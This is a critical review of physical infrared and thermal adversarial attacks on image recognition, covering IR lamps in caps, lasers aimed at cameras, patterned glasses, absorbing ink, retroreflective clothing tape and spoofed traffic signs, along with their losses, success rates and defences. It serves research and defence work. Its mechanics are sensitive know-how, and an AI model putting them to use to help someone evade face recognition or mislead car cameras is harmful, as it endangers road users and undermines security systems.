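# Infrared and heat-absorbing adversarial attacks on image recognition: why earlier methods were mostly untargeted and tied to certain places

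## How cameras see infrared and heat, and what an attacker may want

An infrared adversarial attack changes how an object looks in infrared to make an image recognition system fail. An attacker may shine infrared light on a traffic sign, hide infrared lamps in a hat so that a surveillance system fails to recognise the wearer, or wear clothing that masks body heat from a thermal camera. Humans cannot see infrared, so a passer-by sees an ordinary sign or face while the recognition software receives an altered picture.

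In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) claim that nearly all earlier attacks of this kind let an attacker cause an error but not choose which one. They attribute this to tight limits on the position and shape of the attacker's pattern. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as an infrared attack and what counts as a chosen error.

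### Two kinds of infrared image

Infrared covers wavelengths from 780 nanometres (nm) to 1 millimetre. Two very different parts of this range matter for these attacks.

Near-infrared light has slightly longer wavelengths than red light. People can't see it, but the silicon sensors in phones, webcams and cars can detect it. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put the useful range at 780 to 1,000 nm. Like an ordinary photograph, a near-infrared image records light reflected from surfaces, so it needs a light source such as the sun or a lamp.

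A single pixel on a sensor measures how much light arrives but not its wavelength, so manufacturers put a tiny red, green or blue filter over each pixel, and software works out the colour from neighbouring pixels. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invisible Reflections* that these filters are imperfect and let some infrared through. The camera then adds the infrared to its red, green and blue values in unequal amounts, which makes the area lit by infrared look purple, magenta or sometimes orange.

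Zimmer and colleagues turned this into a simple model. They photographed traffic signs in ambient light of 100 to 6,000 lux, with and without an infrared lamp, and fitted the formula

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

Here VIS_c is the normal value of a colour channel c (red, green or blue), VIS_r is the normal red value, and ρ_c is a factor for that channel. A surface that looks bright in red therefore brightens much more under the lamp than black lettering, whose red value is near zero. In their measurements, the red channel rose most, and the effect shrank as the ambient light grew because the lamp's power stayed the same. Sato and colleagues, who used a 780 nm laser and a different sensor, found the largest rise in blue. The false colour therefore depends on the sensor and the wavelength, and the attacker has little control over it. Kühr and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own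 attack, although near infrared does let them draw shapes.

Thermal infrared needs no lamp, because every object emits it. For things near body temperature, the emission is strongest at a wavelength of about 10,000 nm, roughly ten times the longest wavelength silicon can detect. Thermal cameras therefore use other detector materials, and they usually produce a single-channel image in which warmer surfaces look brighter. The brightness depends on the surface's temperature and on its emissivity, which is how readily it radiates compared with an ideal emitter. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so skin at 305 kelvin gives off about 7% more than a jacket at 300 kelvin with the same emissivity. Differences of that size are enough to make a person stand out from a wall, and an attacker can change them by warming, cooling or covering parts of the scene.

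The term "heat-absorbing material", used in the literature and in the abstract by Zimmer and colleagues, blurs the difference between near and thermal infrared. Hardly any of these materials work by absorbing heat. Aerogel, a very light and porous solid, insulates, so body heat reaches its outer side slowly. That side stays close to air temperature, and the thermal camera records a cool patch. Cooling paste lowers the temperature of the surface, which then emits less infrared. Infrared-absorbing ink works in the near infrared, where it absorbs light that the surface would otherwise reflect and leaves a dark mark in the image from a silicon camera. This effect depends very little on temperature. The ink needs a source of infrared light, whereas an insulating jacket works in complete darkness.

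### The infrared cut filter

Most ordinary cameras do not show the near-infrared effects because they have an infrared cut filter, a layer in front of the sensor that passes visible light and blocks near infrared. Camera makers fit it to keep colours accurate.

An infrared cut filter is a very effective defence against near-infrared attacks. Kühr and colleagues placed a spinning infrared display in front of a traffic sign and photographed it with the same model of Sony sensor, once without a cut filter and once with one. Without the filter, the attack fooled both of their sign classifiers in every image. With it, both classified every image correctly, at an average confidence of about 93%. They tested only one sensor and one attack, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere, because light that never reaches the sensor cannot change the picture. Zimmer and colleagues likewise concede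 that a filter would completely mask their attack, which projects a pattern from a printed film. The main caveat is that filters have different cutoff wavelengths, and one that starts blocking too far into the infrared would let through light just beyond red.

A carmaker might leave out the infrared filter mainly to help with night driving, because a camera that also collects near infrared has more light to work with after dark. Zimmer and colleagues add that filters make lane markings harder to detect, and they point to the cost of fitting one to every camera in every car. Kühr and colleagues note that retrofitting cars already on the road may be infeasible. Zimmer and colleagues also tried protecting the signs instead by covering them with infrared-absorbing film, but found that the film made them considerably harder to recognise in natural light.

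How many vehicles lack the filter is much less certain than the attack papers tend to suggest. Zimmer and colleagues write that filters are "often not installed" in most modern vehicles, relying largely on a review of sensors for autonomous vehicles and on the 2021 paper *I Can See the Light*, which tested infrared lamps against a Tesla Model 3. They also mention sensing systems by Mobileye and Mercedes, two patents, and a commercial camera module that comes without a filter. Sato and colleagues are more careful, saying only that "some" production vehicles lack the filter and that manufacturers seldom disclose such details. The only car they name is the Model 3, based on the same 2021 paper. One of the two automotive cameras in their own tests had its filter removed beforehand, which suggests that it normally has one. Kühr and colleagues used a camera module without a filter and did not test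 a complete commercial vehicle. This evidence supports the claim that some cars are exposed, but it does not come close to establishing that most are.

An infrared cut filter protects a camera that doesn't need near infrared, but this defense doesn't work for thermal cameras. A thermal camera forms its image from heat radiation, so a filter that blocked the attacker's pattern would also block the image.

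### Fooling a classifier or a detector

The software behind these cameras is nearly always a deep neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that such a network gives a wrong output. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic digital version, in which the attacker starts from an image x and looks for a small change δ that makes the network's answer for x + δ differ from its answer for x. The size of δ stays under a fixed limit so that people don't notice the change. In a physical attack, the attacker can alter only the object, not its surroundings, and the change has to still work after printing or projection, in bad light and with a moving camera. An infrared change can be large without being noticed, because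 people cannot see infrared.

Two kinds of network come up often, classifiers and detectors. A classifier scores an image against each of its classes, such as the 43 kinds of German traffic sign in a standard dataset, and outputs the class with the highest score. A detector takes a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects it finds and scores the classes for each box. It reports a box only if the best score exceeds a threshold τ. Some traffic sign systems use a detector to find signs of any kind, then a classifier to identify the sign in the cropped image. Others use a detector alone, which takes less computation but works poorly when there are many sign types.

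Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have the network's internals and can compute its gradient, which is how much each small change to the input would change the scores. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs, each submission being one query, and look at the outputs. They must work by trial and error, or design the pattern on a network of their own and hope that it transfers. Zimmer and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sees the score of every class, for example through a vehicle's debug interface. This is fairly generous for black-box access, because an attacker who sees only the final answer cannot tell how close a failed attempt came to working.

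A pattern that works in one photograph may fail as soon as the car moves half a metre. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many changes to the scene and searches for the pattern with the best average result:

minimise E[ L(ω(x′)) ], averaged over simulated changes ω

Here x′ is the image with the attack applied, and L is a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. Zimmer and colleagues simulate motion blur and changes in viewing angle, distance, rotation, brightness, background and alignment. They keep the ranges modest because overly complex changes make it hard for the search to settle on a pattern.

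An average loss can hide failures from some viewpoints, though. Suppose that a negative loss means success. A pattern that scores −0.30, +0.05 and +0.10 from three viewpoints averages −0.05 but fails from two of them. Another that scores −0.05, −0.06 and −0.07 has almost the same average, −0.06, and succeeds from all three. Results from a real camera at several distances are therefore stronger evidence than a good simulated average.

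### What counts as success

Attackers may have different goals for the same sign. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns the particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. A hiding attack aims to stop the detector from reporting the object at all. Face recognition researchers call the first two goals dodging (not being recognised as oneself) and impersonation (being recognised as a particular other person).

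Written out, with C(x′) for the classifier's answer, s for the true class (the source), t for the chosen class (the target) and fᵢ for the score of class i, the criteria and the losses that Zimmer and colleagues use look like this:

| Goal | Criterion | Loss to push below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | C(x′) ≠ s | fₛ(x′) − highest score among all classes except s |
| Targeted | C(x′) = t | highest score among all classes except t − fₜ(x′) |
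| Hiding | the detector no longer reports the box as class s | highest score among all classes − τ |

The untargeted and targeted formulas are both margin losses. Each subtracts one score from another, and the attack has succeeded once the difference is negative.

An attack can cause a misclassification and still be far from producing the class the attacker wanted. Suppose that after an attack on a stop sign, the classifier's scores are 0.40 for stop, 0.45 for yield and 0.03 for speed limit 50, with the remaining 0.12 spread over other classes. The untargeted margin is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the classifier outputs "yield" and the untargeted attack has worked. If the attacker wanted speed limit 50, the targeted margin is 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42, and the attack has failed badly.

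Pushing harder in the same direction does not help the targeted attacker either. If the stop score drops to 0.10 and the yield score rises to 0.75, the untargeted margin improves to −0.65 while the targeted one worsens to 0.72. A targeted attacker must raise one particular score above all the others, including those of other wrong classes, whose rise would help an untargeted attacker. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but the reverse does not hold. In Wang and colleagues' geometric description, an untargeted attack moves toward the nearest boundary between the true class and any other, whereas the region of the chosen class may be far away.

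For hiding, suppose that a detector with a threshold of 0.30 produced the original scores. The loss is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, so by that measure the attack has failed, and the car now detects a yield sign. The example does meet Zimmer and colleagues' written criterion, which requires only that the detector no longer report the box as a stop sign. Their loss is stricter and requires every class to score below the threshold, which matches the ordinary meaning of hiding. Sato and colleagues use a looser definition and count an attack as successful if the system either misreads the sign or misses it, so a success rate in their paper can combine two of the goals. Anyone comparing percentages across papers first has to check how each paper defines success.

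Zimmer and colleagues rank targeted attacks as the most dangerous. In their view, hiding and untargeted attacks mostly disrupt service, while a targeted attack can make a car speed up at a stop sign. The ranking is debatable for hiding, since a car that never detects the stop sign may also drive through the junction. It is more convincing for untargeted attacks, because a stop sign misread as "yield" will probably still slow the car down, and the attacker can't control whether the error is harmless.

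### The claim

Zimmer and colleagues published their paper at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They claim in the abstract that "almost all existing approaches" can mount only untargeted attacks and need heavy optimisation because the application restricts things like location and shape. They go further in the related-work section, where they say that "all existing works can only be effective in the untargeted attack setting" because the range of possible patterns is limited.

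Besides the word "almost", the two sentences seem to differ in scope. In the abstract, "almost all" follows a mention of both infrared light and heat-absorbing material, so it seems to include thermal attacks. In the related-work section, "all" comes at the end of a paragraph about silicon cameras, where Zimmer and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition, one that fakes traffic signals and one that shines a laser on signs. They don't say which exceptions "almost" allows for. They also present their method as the first to "reliably mount laser-free targeted attacks" in the infrared, although they say in the introduction that the laser attacks could not target specific classes anyway.

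Both the claim that earlier attacks were mostly untargeted and the explanation for it need testing. Limits on an attack's place and shape could well keep an attacker from reaching a chosen class, because they leave fewer values to adjust to raise that class's score above all the others. But an attack may also be untargeted because the attacker didn't need a target. Someone who wants to evade a detector gains nothing from being labelled as something else. For each earlier attack, we therefore need to find out whether its makers were unable to choose the error or never tried.

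## Infrared light used against face recognition

In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) put small infrared lamps in the peak of a cap to light the wearer's face. They wanted the wearer to be able to evade face recognition or be recognized as a specific other person. They describe their work as the first on infrared adversarial examples against face recognition, so researchers in this field were attempting targeted attacks from the start.

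### How a system compares faces

A face recognition system, unlike a traffic sign classifier with its fixed list of classes, has to handle people who weren't in its training data. It therefore uses a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart.

Zhou and colleagues attacked FaceNet, a network that Google researchers published in 2015. FaceNet reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard public set of face photographs. To compare two faces, FaceNet users subtract one face's embedding, a list of numbers, from the other's, square the differences and add them up. This squared distance is 0 for identical embeddings and can't exceed 4. Zhou and colleagues counted any pair with a distance below 1.242 as the same person.

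Before any of this happens, other software has to find the face. It looks for landmarks such as the eyes and lips, then uses them to crop and centre the picture. An attacker can therefore go after either step. If f is the embedding network, x the attacker's normal photo, x′ the photo with infrared light, y a photo of the victim and d the squared distance, the goals are:

- Dodging: d( f(x′), f(x) ) > 1.242, or the software finds no face at all
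- Impersonation: d( f(x′), f(y) ) < 1.242

Impersonation can be easier than a targeted attack on a sign classifier, where the attacker has to make one class score higher than every other. A laptop that unlocks by face compares the face only with its owner's, so an attacker only has to bring the computed distance between the two faces below a threshold. When a system searches a whole database for the closest match, the attacker must also be closer to the victim than to anyone else on file. Zhou and colleagues tested one-to-one comparison.

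### Hiding the face

To dodge recognition, Zhou and colleagues attacked the landmark software. With enough infrared light on the face, the software finds no landmarks, so the system cannot crop the face and never computes an embedding. The light doesn't need a carefully designed pattern.

The paper's 100% success rate for dodging comes from one five-second video of one person. He turned his head as far as he could, and the software found no face in any frame. This shows that the effect is real for that person, camera and landmark program, but it is weak evidence about other software. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran two current face detectors on published pictures of Privacy Visor, an older pair of glasses with infrared lamps, and both detectors found the faces. The test used only a few pictures copied from a paper, and Privacy Visor is a different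 device from the cap, but it shows that a result against one detector may not hold for another.

Wang and colleagues also object to the word "dodging". If the software finds no face, the attacker has disabled recognition, which is called a hiding attack when the target is a traffic sign. The difference matters at a gate that admits anyone who isn't on a blacklist but opens only after the software detects a face. A person whose face isn't detected stays outside.

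### Designing light spots for a chosen victim

An impersonator has to use light to move the embedding towards one particular person while still letting the software find the face, so flooding the face with light won't work. An ordinary optimiser would change pixels all over the photograph, but no set of lamps could reproduce the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore modelled the spots that a lamp can make and let the optimiser change only the model's settings.

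Each modelled spot is a circle that is brightest in the middle and fades outwards along a bell curve. It has four adjustable values: two coordinates for its centre, a size σ and a brightness s. To find its colour, which depends on the camera, Zhou and colleagues photographed a person with and without an infrared spot and compared the two pictures. The red, green and blue values rose in the ratio 0.0852 : 0.0533 : 0.1521, so blue gained nearly three times as much as green and the spot looked purple. The model adds up the spots l₁ to l₅, colours them in this ratio, multiplies them by an overall strength amp, and adds the result to the attacker's photo:

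I_syn = I_atk + amp · colour( l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅ )

The optimiser then looks for the settings that bring this synthetic picture as close as possible to the victim's photo, I_vtm:

minimise d( f(I_syn), f(I_vtm) ) over amp and the position, size and brightness of each spot

Five spots with four values each, plus the overall strength, make 21 adjustable values. An attacker who could edit every pixel of a 100-by-100 colour image would have 30,000. Zhou and colleagues attribute their attack's lower success rate, compared with earlier attacks that changed many pixels, to having so few values to adjust. They also believe this makes the patterns more tolerant of errors when someone builds them. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a slightly misplaced blurry spot changes the picture less than a misplaced fine pattern would.

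The search took a few minutes at most on an ordinary computer. It ran for 200 steps of about half a second each, with up to 200 more to refine a pattern that already worked. It relied on white-box access, which Zhou and colleagues defend by arguing that developers often use well-known pretrained networks instead of training their own. They suggest that a black-box attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and measuring how the distance changes. With 21 values, this would take 22 queries per step, or 4,400 for 200 steps. That is feasible if the system returns the distance, but they did not try it.

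### Why the lamps needed calibration

The modelled spots only roughly match real ones, which aren't circles because a face is curved and the lamp's light usually hits it at an angle. When the wearer set the lamps by eye, he rarely got the distance below the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a program to help the wearer match the spots of light to the calculated ones. It photographs him with the lamps off and on, subtracts one picture from the other to isolate the spots, and compares their position, size and brightness with the calculated values. It then shows him what to correct and displays the current distance to the victim as he works. About five minutes of adjustment greatly reduced the distance, although in one case it stayed above the threshold.

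In the last stage, the wearer started from the calculated pattern and adjusted the lamps by hand in whatever way reduced the network's measured distance between his face and the victim's. He could sometimes reach a smaller distance than the optimiser had predicted, because the best settings for real lamps on a real face differ from the best settings for circles on a photograph. He needed a running copy of the recognition network and a photo of the victim, and he had to keep the lamps in position afterwards.

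### The attacker and victim must already be alike

Zhou and colleagues carried out four physical impersonations, all with the same wearer. They searched LFW for photographs of people whom FaceNet could only just tell apart from him, at a distance between 1.242 and 1.4, and picked four at random as victims. After calibration and tuning, he got below the 1.242 threshold for all four.

Four out of four is a good result, but it covers only near-lookalikes of one man. Zhou and colleagues also seem to have measured his distance to the same photographs they had used as the optimiser's targets. A real system would have its own photo of the victim, probably with different lighting and expression, and the distance to that photo could be larger. They kept the experiment small for safety. They estimated that the light on the wearer's face was about one and a half times as strong as sunlight, and he rested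 for five minutes after each minute of exposure.

The usually quoted figure of "over 70%" comes from a separate study on a computer. Zhou and colleagues used photos of three volunteers as the attackers, sorted the LFW photographs by their distance from each attacker, and ran the optimiser for every pair in three distance ranges. The table gives the share of victims for whom the optimiser found a pattern that brought the distance below 1.242.

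| Distance before the attack | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 75% | 76% | 73% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 14% | 19% | 19% |

Only the top row is above 70%. Zhou and colleagues excluded victims whose distance from the attacker was above 1.7, reasoning that someone who looked more like the victim should carry out the attack instead. The patterns lowered the distance by about 0.23 on average. A starting distance of 1.35 would therefore fall to about 1.12, well inside the threshold, while 1.60 would fall to 1.37, still outside it. Zhou and colleagues put the practical limit for the starting distance at about 1.45.

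The study found that, in theory, a suitable pattern exists for over 70% of the most similar victims, but nobody wore lamps for any of these pairs. One wearer tried four patterns, and it is unknown how many of the others a wearer could reproduce. In March 2018 the trade site Biometric Update missed this distinction in *Researchers develop LED projection attack causing false positives with facial recognition*, writing that attackers who resembled their targets "were successfully authenticated over 70 percent of the time".

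Wang and colleagues are harsher, and list the attack as capable only of untargeted impersonation. But Zhou and colleagues picked each victim before the search, aimed the optimiser at that victim's embedding, and measured the distance to that victim. Their choice of victims was narrow, but the attack still meets Wang and colleagues' own definition of targeted impersonation, which is being recognised as a selected person. Zimmer and colleagues' claim to the first reliable laser-free targeted attack therefore depends heavily on the word "reliable". Wang and colleagues' other criticisms are fairer. They point out that the synthetic pictures don't look much like the photographs of the lit face, and that Zhou and colleagues never checked the large computer study against physical attacks.

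### A laser aimed at the camera

Wang and colleagues' own attack, Agile, uses a small laser in a pair of glasses to shine light straight into the camera, without altering the face itself. Because laser light has a very narrow spectrum, its waves interfere in an orderly way as they pass through the camera's lenses, forming rings around a bright central dot. This pattern appears over the attacker's face in the picture. The dot saturates some pixels, the rings raise the red values of others, and the face looks blurred.

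Wang and colleagues describe the light as invisible infrared, but one of the two lasers they name emits at 685 nm, which is within the range they give for human vision. The other emits at 785 nm, just inside the near infrared.

The attacker can't choose the pattern of light, because the optics determine the shape of the rings. In the simplest version, the attacker can adjust only the laser's strength. A weak beam may move the face's embedding close enough to another person's for a match. A stronger beam covers so much of the face that the system no longer recognises the attacker, and beyond a certain strength the system finds no face. The effect also varies from person to person, so a setting that lets one attacker avoid recognition may cause another to be misidentified as someone else.

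Wang and colleagues first tried all 190 strength settings in turn. In dodging tests with five attackers against FaceNet, an average of only 18 settings (9.4%) worked. This method is useless for a real dodger, who must stay unrecognised the whole time, because the first setting that failed would expose him.

An impersonator has an easier task in this respect, since one match is enough and a failed attempt only wastes time. Even so, attacks on chosen victims rarely worked. Wang and colleagues picked five targets at random from LFW and had 15 attackers try all 190 settings against each, or 2,850 attempts per target. The attempts succeeded 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0 times, so the best rate was 0.77%. An attack took almost five minutes on average.

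When the attackers didn't have to impersonate a particular person, all 15 passed as at least one person in a database of 1,000. The two tests may not have used the same recognition network, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is very large. Success also depends on how the system measures distance. In a simulation with 15 laser settings per attacker, the attackers matched 722 of the people in the database under one distance measure, 370 under another and 181 under a third.

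To address the poor targeted results, Agile simulates attacks beforehand to find which are worth trying. The software models the rings at each strength, blends them into photos of the available attackers, and runs the pictures through a copy of the recognition system. It then suggests a small range of strengths and, for impersonation, the attacker with the best chance against the chosen victim. Zhou and colleagues had already remarked that a group could send whichever member looked most like the victim, and Agile uses its simulations to choose that person.

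Wang and colleagues give, for example, a success rate of 80% within eight seconds, but they don't say whether it refers to dodging or impersonation. It isn't comparable with the 0.77% because it applies after the software has discarded the attempts that were likely to fail. The calculation saves time, but it does little to help attackers impersonate the two targets whom none of the 15 attackers could impersonate at any strength. Wang and colleagues say that those faces were too far from the attackers' for a small disturbance to close the distance, and that recruiting more attackers would help. Attackers using Agile can therefore choose a victim only if someone in the group already has a face that the laser can push across the threshold.

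The guided version also assumes that the attacker knows the faces in the database, the networks that the system uses and the parameters of its camera. Wang and colleagues report that Agile also works in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the database but not the networks, and in a black-box setting, where the attacker knows neither. These tests include commercial recognition models. In every setting, the attacker stands within about 60 cm of the camera and points the laser at it, and the system keeps filming until it identifies someone. These conditions fit an unattended entry gate quite well, but not a surveillance camera across a street.

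### Later work and defences

No one seems to have independently replicated either attack. Wang and colleagues came closest when they observed that a strong laser makes a face undetectable, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' dodging result, but they used a different light source. *Omni-Angle Assault*, a 2025 paper, counts infrared attacks among the existing methods that often have limited effect and poor robustness. It replaces infrared with ultraviolet lamps on a hat and reports better black-box success from several angles.

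Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an infrared projector could replace the lamps and give the attacker control over almost every pixel. *ProjAttacker* (2025) uses a projector on faces in a similar way. It reports that earlier physical attacks struggle to impersonate more than one target and often fail liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Zhou and colleagues did not include such a check in their tests.

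Zhou and colleagues reject the infrared cut filter as a defence, arguing that surveillance cameras need infrared at night and that a filter would cost too much for ordinary login cameras. They also found that all the phones and laptops they tried, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s, were sensitive to infrared. This is only limited evidence that the attack would work on those devices, because a camera with an imperfect filter may still show a bright infrared lamp as a faint dot, while the attack needs spots strong enough to alter a face. The night-time argument is better, although many surveillance cameras put a filter in front of the sensor by day and remove it only after dark. Zhou and colleagues also propose that a system could look for infrared spots before it computes an embedding, much as their calibration program does. They didn't measure how well this would work, but an attacker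 would find it hard to disguise the purple spots because he can't change their colour.

An infrared cut filter can't protect a face recognition system that relies on near infrared. Windows Hello and Apple's Face ID light the face with infrared so that they also work in the dark. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang fooled a widely used commercial system of this type with a presentation attack, which shows the camera a video of the victim instead of a live person. This lets the attacker impersonate a chosen person without having to search for light spots or find a lookalike. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) also attacks near-infrared face recognition, but with a patch instead of a lamp or a screen.

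## Glasses, ink and clothing seen by near-infrared cameras

Near-infrared face recognition systems light the face with their own lamps, typically at about 850 nm, and many surveillance cameras do the same at night. An attacker can exploit this without a lamp or laser by wearing something that reflects more or less of the camera's light than skin or cloth does.

### One brightness value for each point

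A colour sensor produces a grey picture under an 850 nm lamp. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, explain that the red, green and blue filters over the pixels all pass nearly the same amount of light at that wavelength. Some cameras do record infrared unequally, which is why the lamps in Zhou and colleagues' cap left purple spots. But under a lamp with a narrow range of wavelengths, the inequality adds no information. The value of colour channel c at a point p is roughly

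V_c(p) = k_c · E(p) · r(p)

Here E is the lamp light that reaches the point, r is the fraction of it that the surface reflects towards the lens, and k_c is a constant for the channel. A new material changes r, so all three channels rise or fall together. The attacker can therefore make a point lighter or darker but can't choose its colour.

Clothing also loses its patterns, because dyes that look very different to people reflect almost the same share of light at 850 nm. A brightly patterned shirt may therefore appear plain and pale.

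Researchers disagree about whether near-infrared imaging makes a recognition system safer. Some think an attacker can manipulate less when images have a single channel and vary little. Niu and colleagues argue instead that a network trained on such uniform images will fail on an unusual one.

An attacker can darken a point with ink, toner or plastic that reflects little near infrared. To brighten it, Niu and colleagues used retroreflective tape, which sends light back toward its source. Surveillance cameras usually have their lamps mounted around the lens, so the returning light enters the camera and the tape appears white in the image from almost any angle, even if it is black in visible light.

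### Eyeglasses with a printed pattern

Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* (ESORICS 2023) tested whether near-infrared face recognition really is harder to fool. Their attackers wore eyeglass frames printed with a grey pattern.

The systems they attacked take a near-infrared photo and search a database of ordinary colour photos for the most similar face. The systems measure similarity by the cosine similarity of the photos' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. An impersonator's photo therefore has to match the target more closely than it matches anyone else in the database, which wasn't required of the wearer in Zhou and colleagues' attack.

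Let s_w be the similarity to the wearer's own database photo, s_t the similarity to the target's and s_c the similarity to that of any person c. The optimiser changes the pattern on the frames to make one of these quantities as large as possible:

- Dodging: (highest s_c among everyone except the wearer) − s_w
- Impersonation: 6·s_t − 6·s_w − 15·H, where H is the average of max(0, s_c − s_t + 0.2) over everyone in the database

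H penalises every rival whose similarity is within 0.2 of the target's. If the target's similarity is 0.50, a rival at 0.45 adds 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.15 to the average, while a rival at 0.25 adds nothing. This margin is meant to keep the target first even after imperfect printing. On edited photos, 91% of attempts using H succeeded, compared with 84% using a formula that only raised the similarity to the target.

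The frames cover 8% of the picture, or about 4,000 pixels in a crop of 224 by 224, and the optimiser can set a grey value for each. But when Cohen and Sharif printed the full grey scale from 0 to 255 and photographed it in near infrared, the photographs contained only values from about 40 to 180. They therefore penalised greys outside this range. They also penalised sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which would be hard to print and photograph accurately.

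To make the pattern work on a moving head, they used expectation over transformation, largely with real photos. They took 20 near-infrared pictures of each attacker, who moved their face slightly in a circle, and searched for a pattern that worked well on average across the pictures. During the search, they also rotated the glasses frames by up to 2 degrees and shifted them by up to 2 pixels relative to the face, because glasses sit slightly differently each time they are worn. This covers small movements of someone facing the camera, but not a head turned to the side.

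Three people acted as attackers in the physical tests. Each wore one pattern for dodging and another for impersonation against each of six models, and Cohen and Sharif took ten photos of each attempt. They chose the targets at random, whereas Zhou and colleagues had searched for near-lookalikes. The table gives the number of photos in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Dodging, out of 30 | Impersonation by attacker 1, out of 10 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
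|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 28 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, full database | 30 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people | 30 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| LightCNN-Rob (defended) | 29 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| ResNeSt | 30 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

On average, including the defended model, dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photos and impersonation in 77.77%. Without that model, impersonation succeeded in 129 of 150 photos, or 86%.

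These percentages are less precise than they look, because ten photos of one person in one pair of glasses provide little more information than one photo. Twelve of the 18 impersonations worked in all ten photos, and two worked in none. Each model also had its own random targets, which makes the models hard to compare. For example, Attacker 1 failed completely against a database of 100 people, although impersonation should be easier with a smaller database because it contains fewer other people the system could match. Five of the six models are also versions of the same network.

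The defended model was trained with Defense against Occlusion Attacks, a form of adversarial training. During training, an algorithm fills a rectangle in each photo with a pattern designed to mislead the network, and the network learns to recognise the person anyway. This lowered accuracy on normal photos only slightly, from 99.80% to 99.56%. In the physical tests, dodging still succeeded in 96.66% of photos and impersonation in 36.66%. Nearly all the impersonation successes came from one attacker, who passed as the target every time. The much larger test on edited photos is better evidence that the defence works against impersonation, as the success rate fell from 91% to 53%. The success rate for dodging stayed at 100% in that test.

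This gap likely exists because more answers count as success for a dodger than for an impersonator. With 361 people in the database, a dodger succeeds if the system returns any of the 360 wrong names, while an impersonator needs one particular name. A defence can make the embedding harder to move without stopping it from reaching the nearest wrong person.

All these results required white-box access. When Cohen and Sharif tried glasses designed for one version of LightCNN on another, dodging worked in 23% to 63% of photos and impersonation in at most 37%. Impersonation never transferred between ResNeSt and the other models. Glasses made for LightCNN-DVG didn't even let the wearer dodge ResNeSt, so the effect must depend on the pattern and not just on wearing unusual frames. All the photos came from one dark room. Hu and colleagues doubt that accessories like these would pass a commercial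 system's check that a face is real.

Even so, the glasses are a counterexample to Zimmer and colleagues' statement that all existing infrared attacks work only when untargeted. Cohen and Sharif chose the victims in advance, used no laser and usually succeeded. Zimmer and colleagues may have meant only attacks that add infrared light to the scene, but their claim to the first reliable laser-free targeted attacks "in the infrared domain" is broader than that.

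The glasses also raise a problem for their explanation, because an eyeglass frame severely restricts the pattern's place and shape, yet the attackers could still impersonate chosen people. They probably made up for the restriction by adjusting thousands of grey values inside the frame, whereas Zhou and colleagues had only 21 values to adjust. White-box access must have helped too.

### Ink on the skin

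Infrared-absorbing ink gives the attacker nearly the opposite choices from patterned glasses. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, the attacker can choose the shapes and positions of several patches on the face, but the ink can only make the skin look darker to the near-infrared camera. People nearby can see the glasses but not the ink patches.

Ink on a real face doesn't photograph as a flat black shape, so a design that works on an edited photo may fail on skin. The researchers therefore modeled how skin reflects near-infrared light and used the model to simulate the patches. This brought the simulated pixel values closer to those a camera records.

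They then ran an evolutionary search over the shapes and positions. Such a search works in a black-box setting: it tries many sets of patches, keeps those that do best against the recognition model and varies them to produce the next round.

In the physical tests, which covered only dodging, the ink succeeded in an average of 82.46% of video frames across the models, compared with 64.18% for existing methods. It kept working across various face postures. The paper doesn't state how many volunteers took part. The ink would also be less useful than the per-frame rate suggests to someone who has to stay unrecognised throughout a video, because the system still identified the wearer in more than one frame in six.

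The ink attack can target a chosen person, but the researchers tested impersonation only on edited images, so it is unknown whether this would work on a real face.

### Tape on clothing at night

Niu and colleagues presented their attack on night-time person detection at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2023. It is a hiding attack, so it has no target class. They covered clothes with retroreflective tape, which looks white to the camera, and electrical insulating tape, which looks dark. "Insulating" refers only to electricity, and the tape looks dark because it reflects little near infrared.

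To design the pattern, Niu and colleagues divided a computer model of the human body into 31 parts, each either black or white. The head, hands and feet are hard to cover with tape, so in one version they fixed those five parts as black. That left 26 parts to colour and about 67 million possible patterns. A genetic algorithm kept 1,000 patterns at a time and favoured those that gave the detector the lowest average confidence. It tested them on bodies in many poses, from different directions and against real near-infrared backgrounds.

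The search was a black-box attack on YOLOv5, a widely used detector. Scoring 1,000 patterns on a batch of 300 images takes up to 300,000 queries per round, which is feasible with a freely available detector on the attacker's own computer but much less feasible with someone else's surveillance system.

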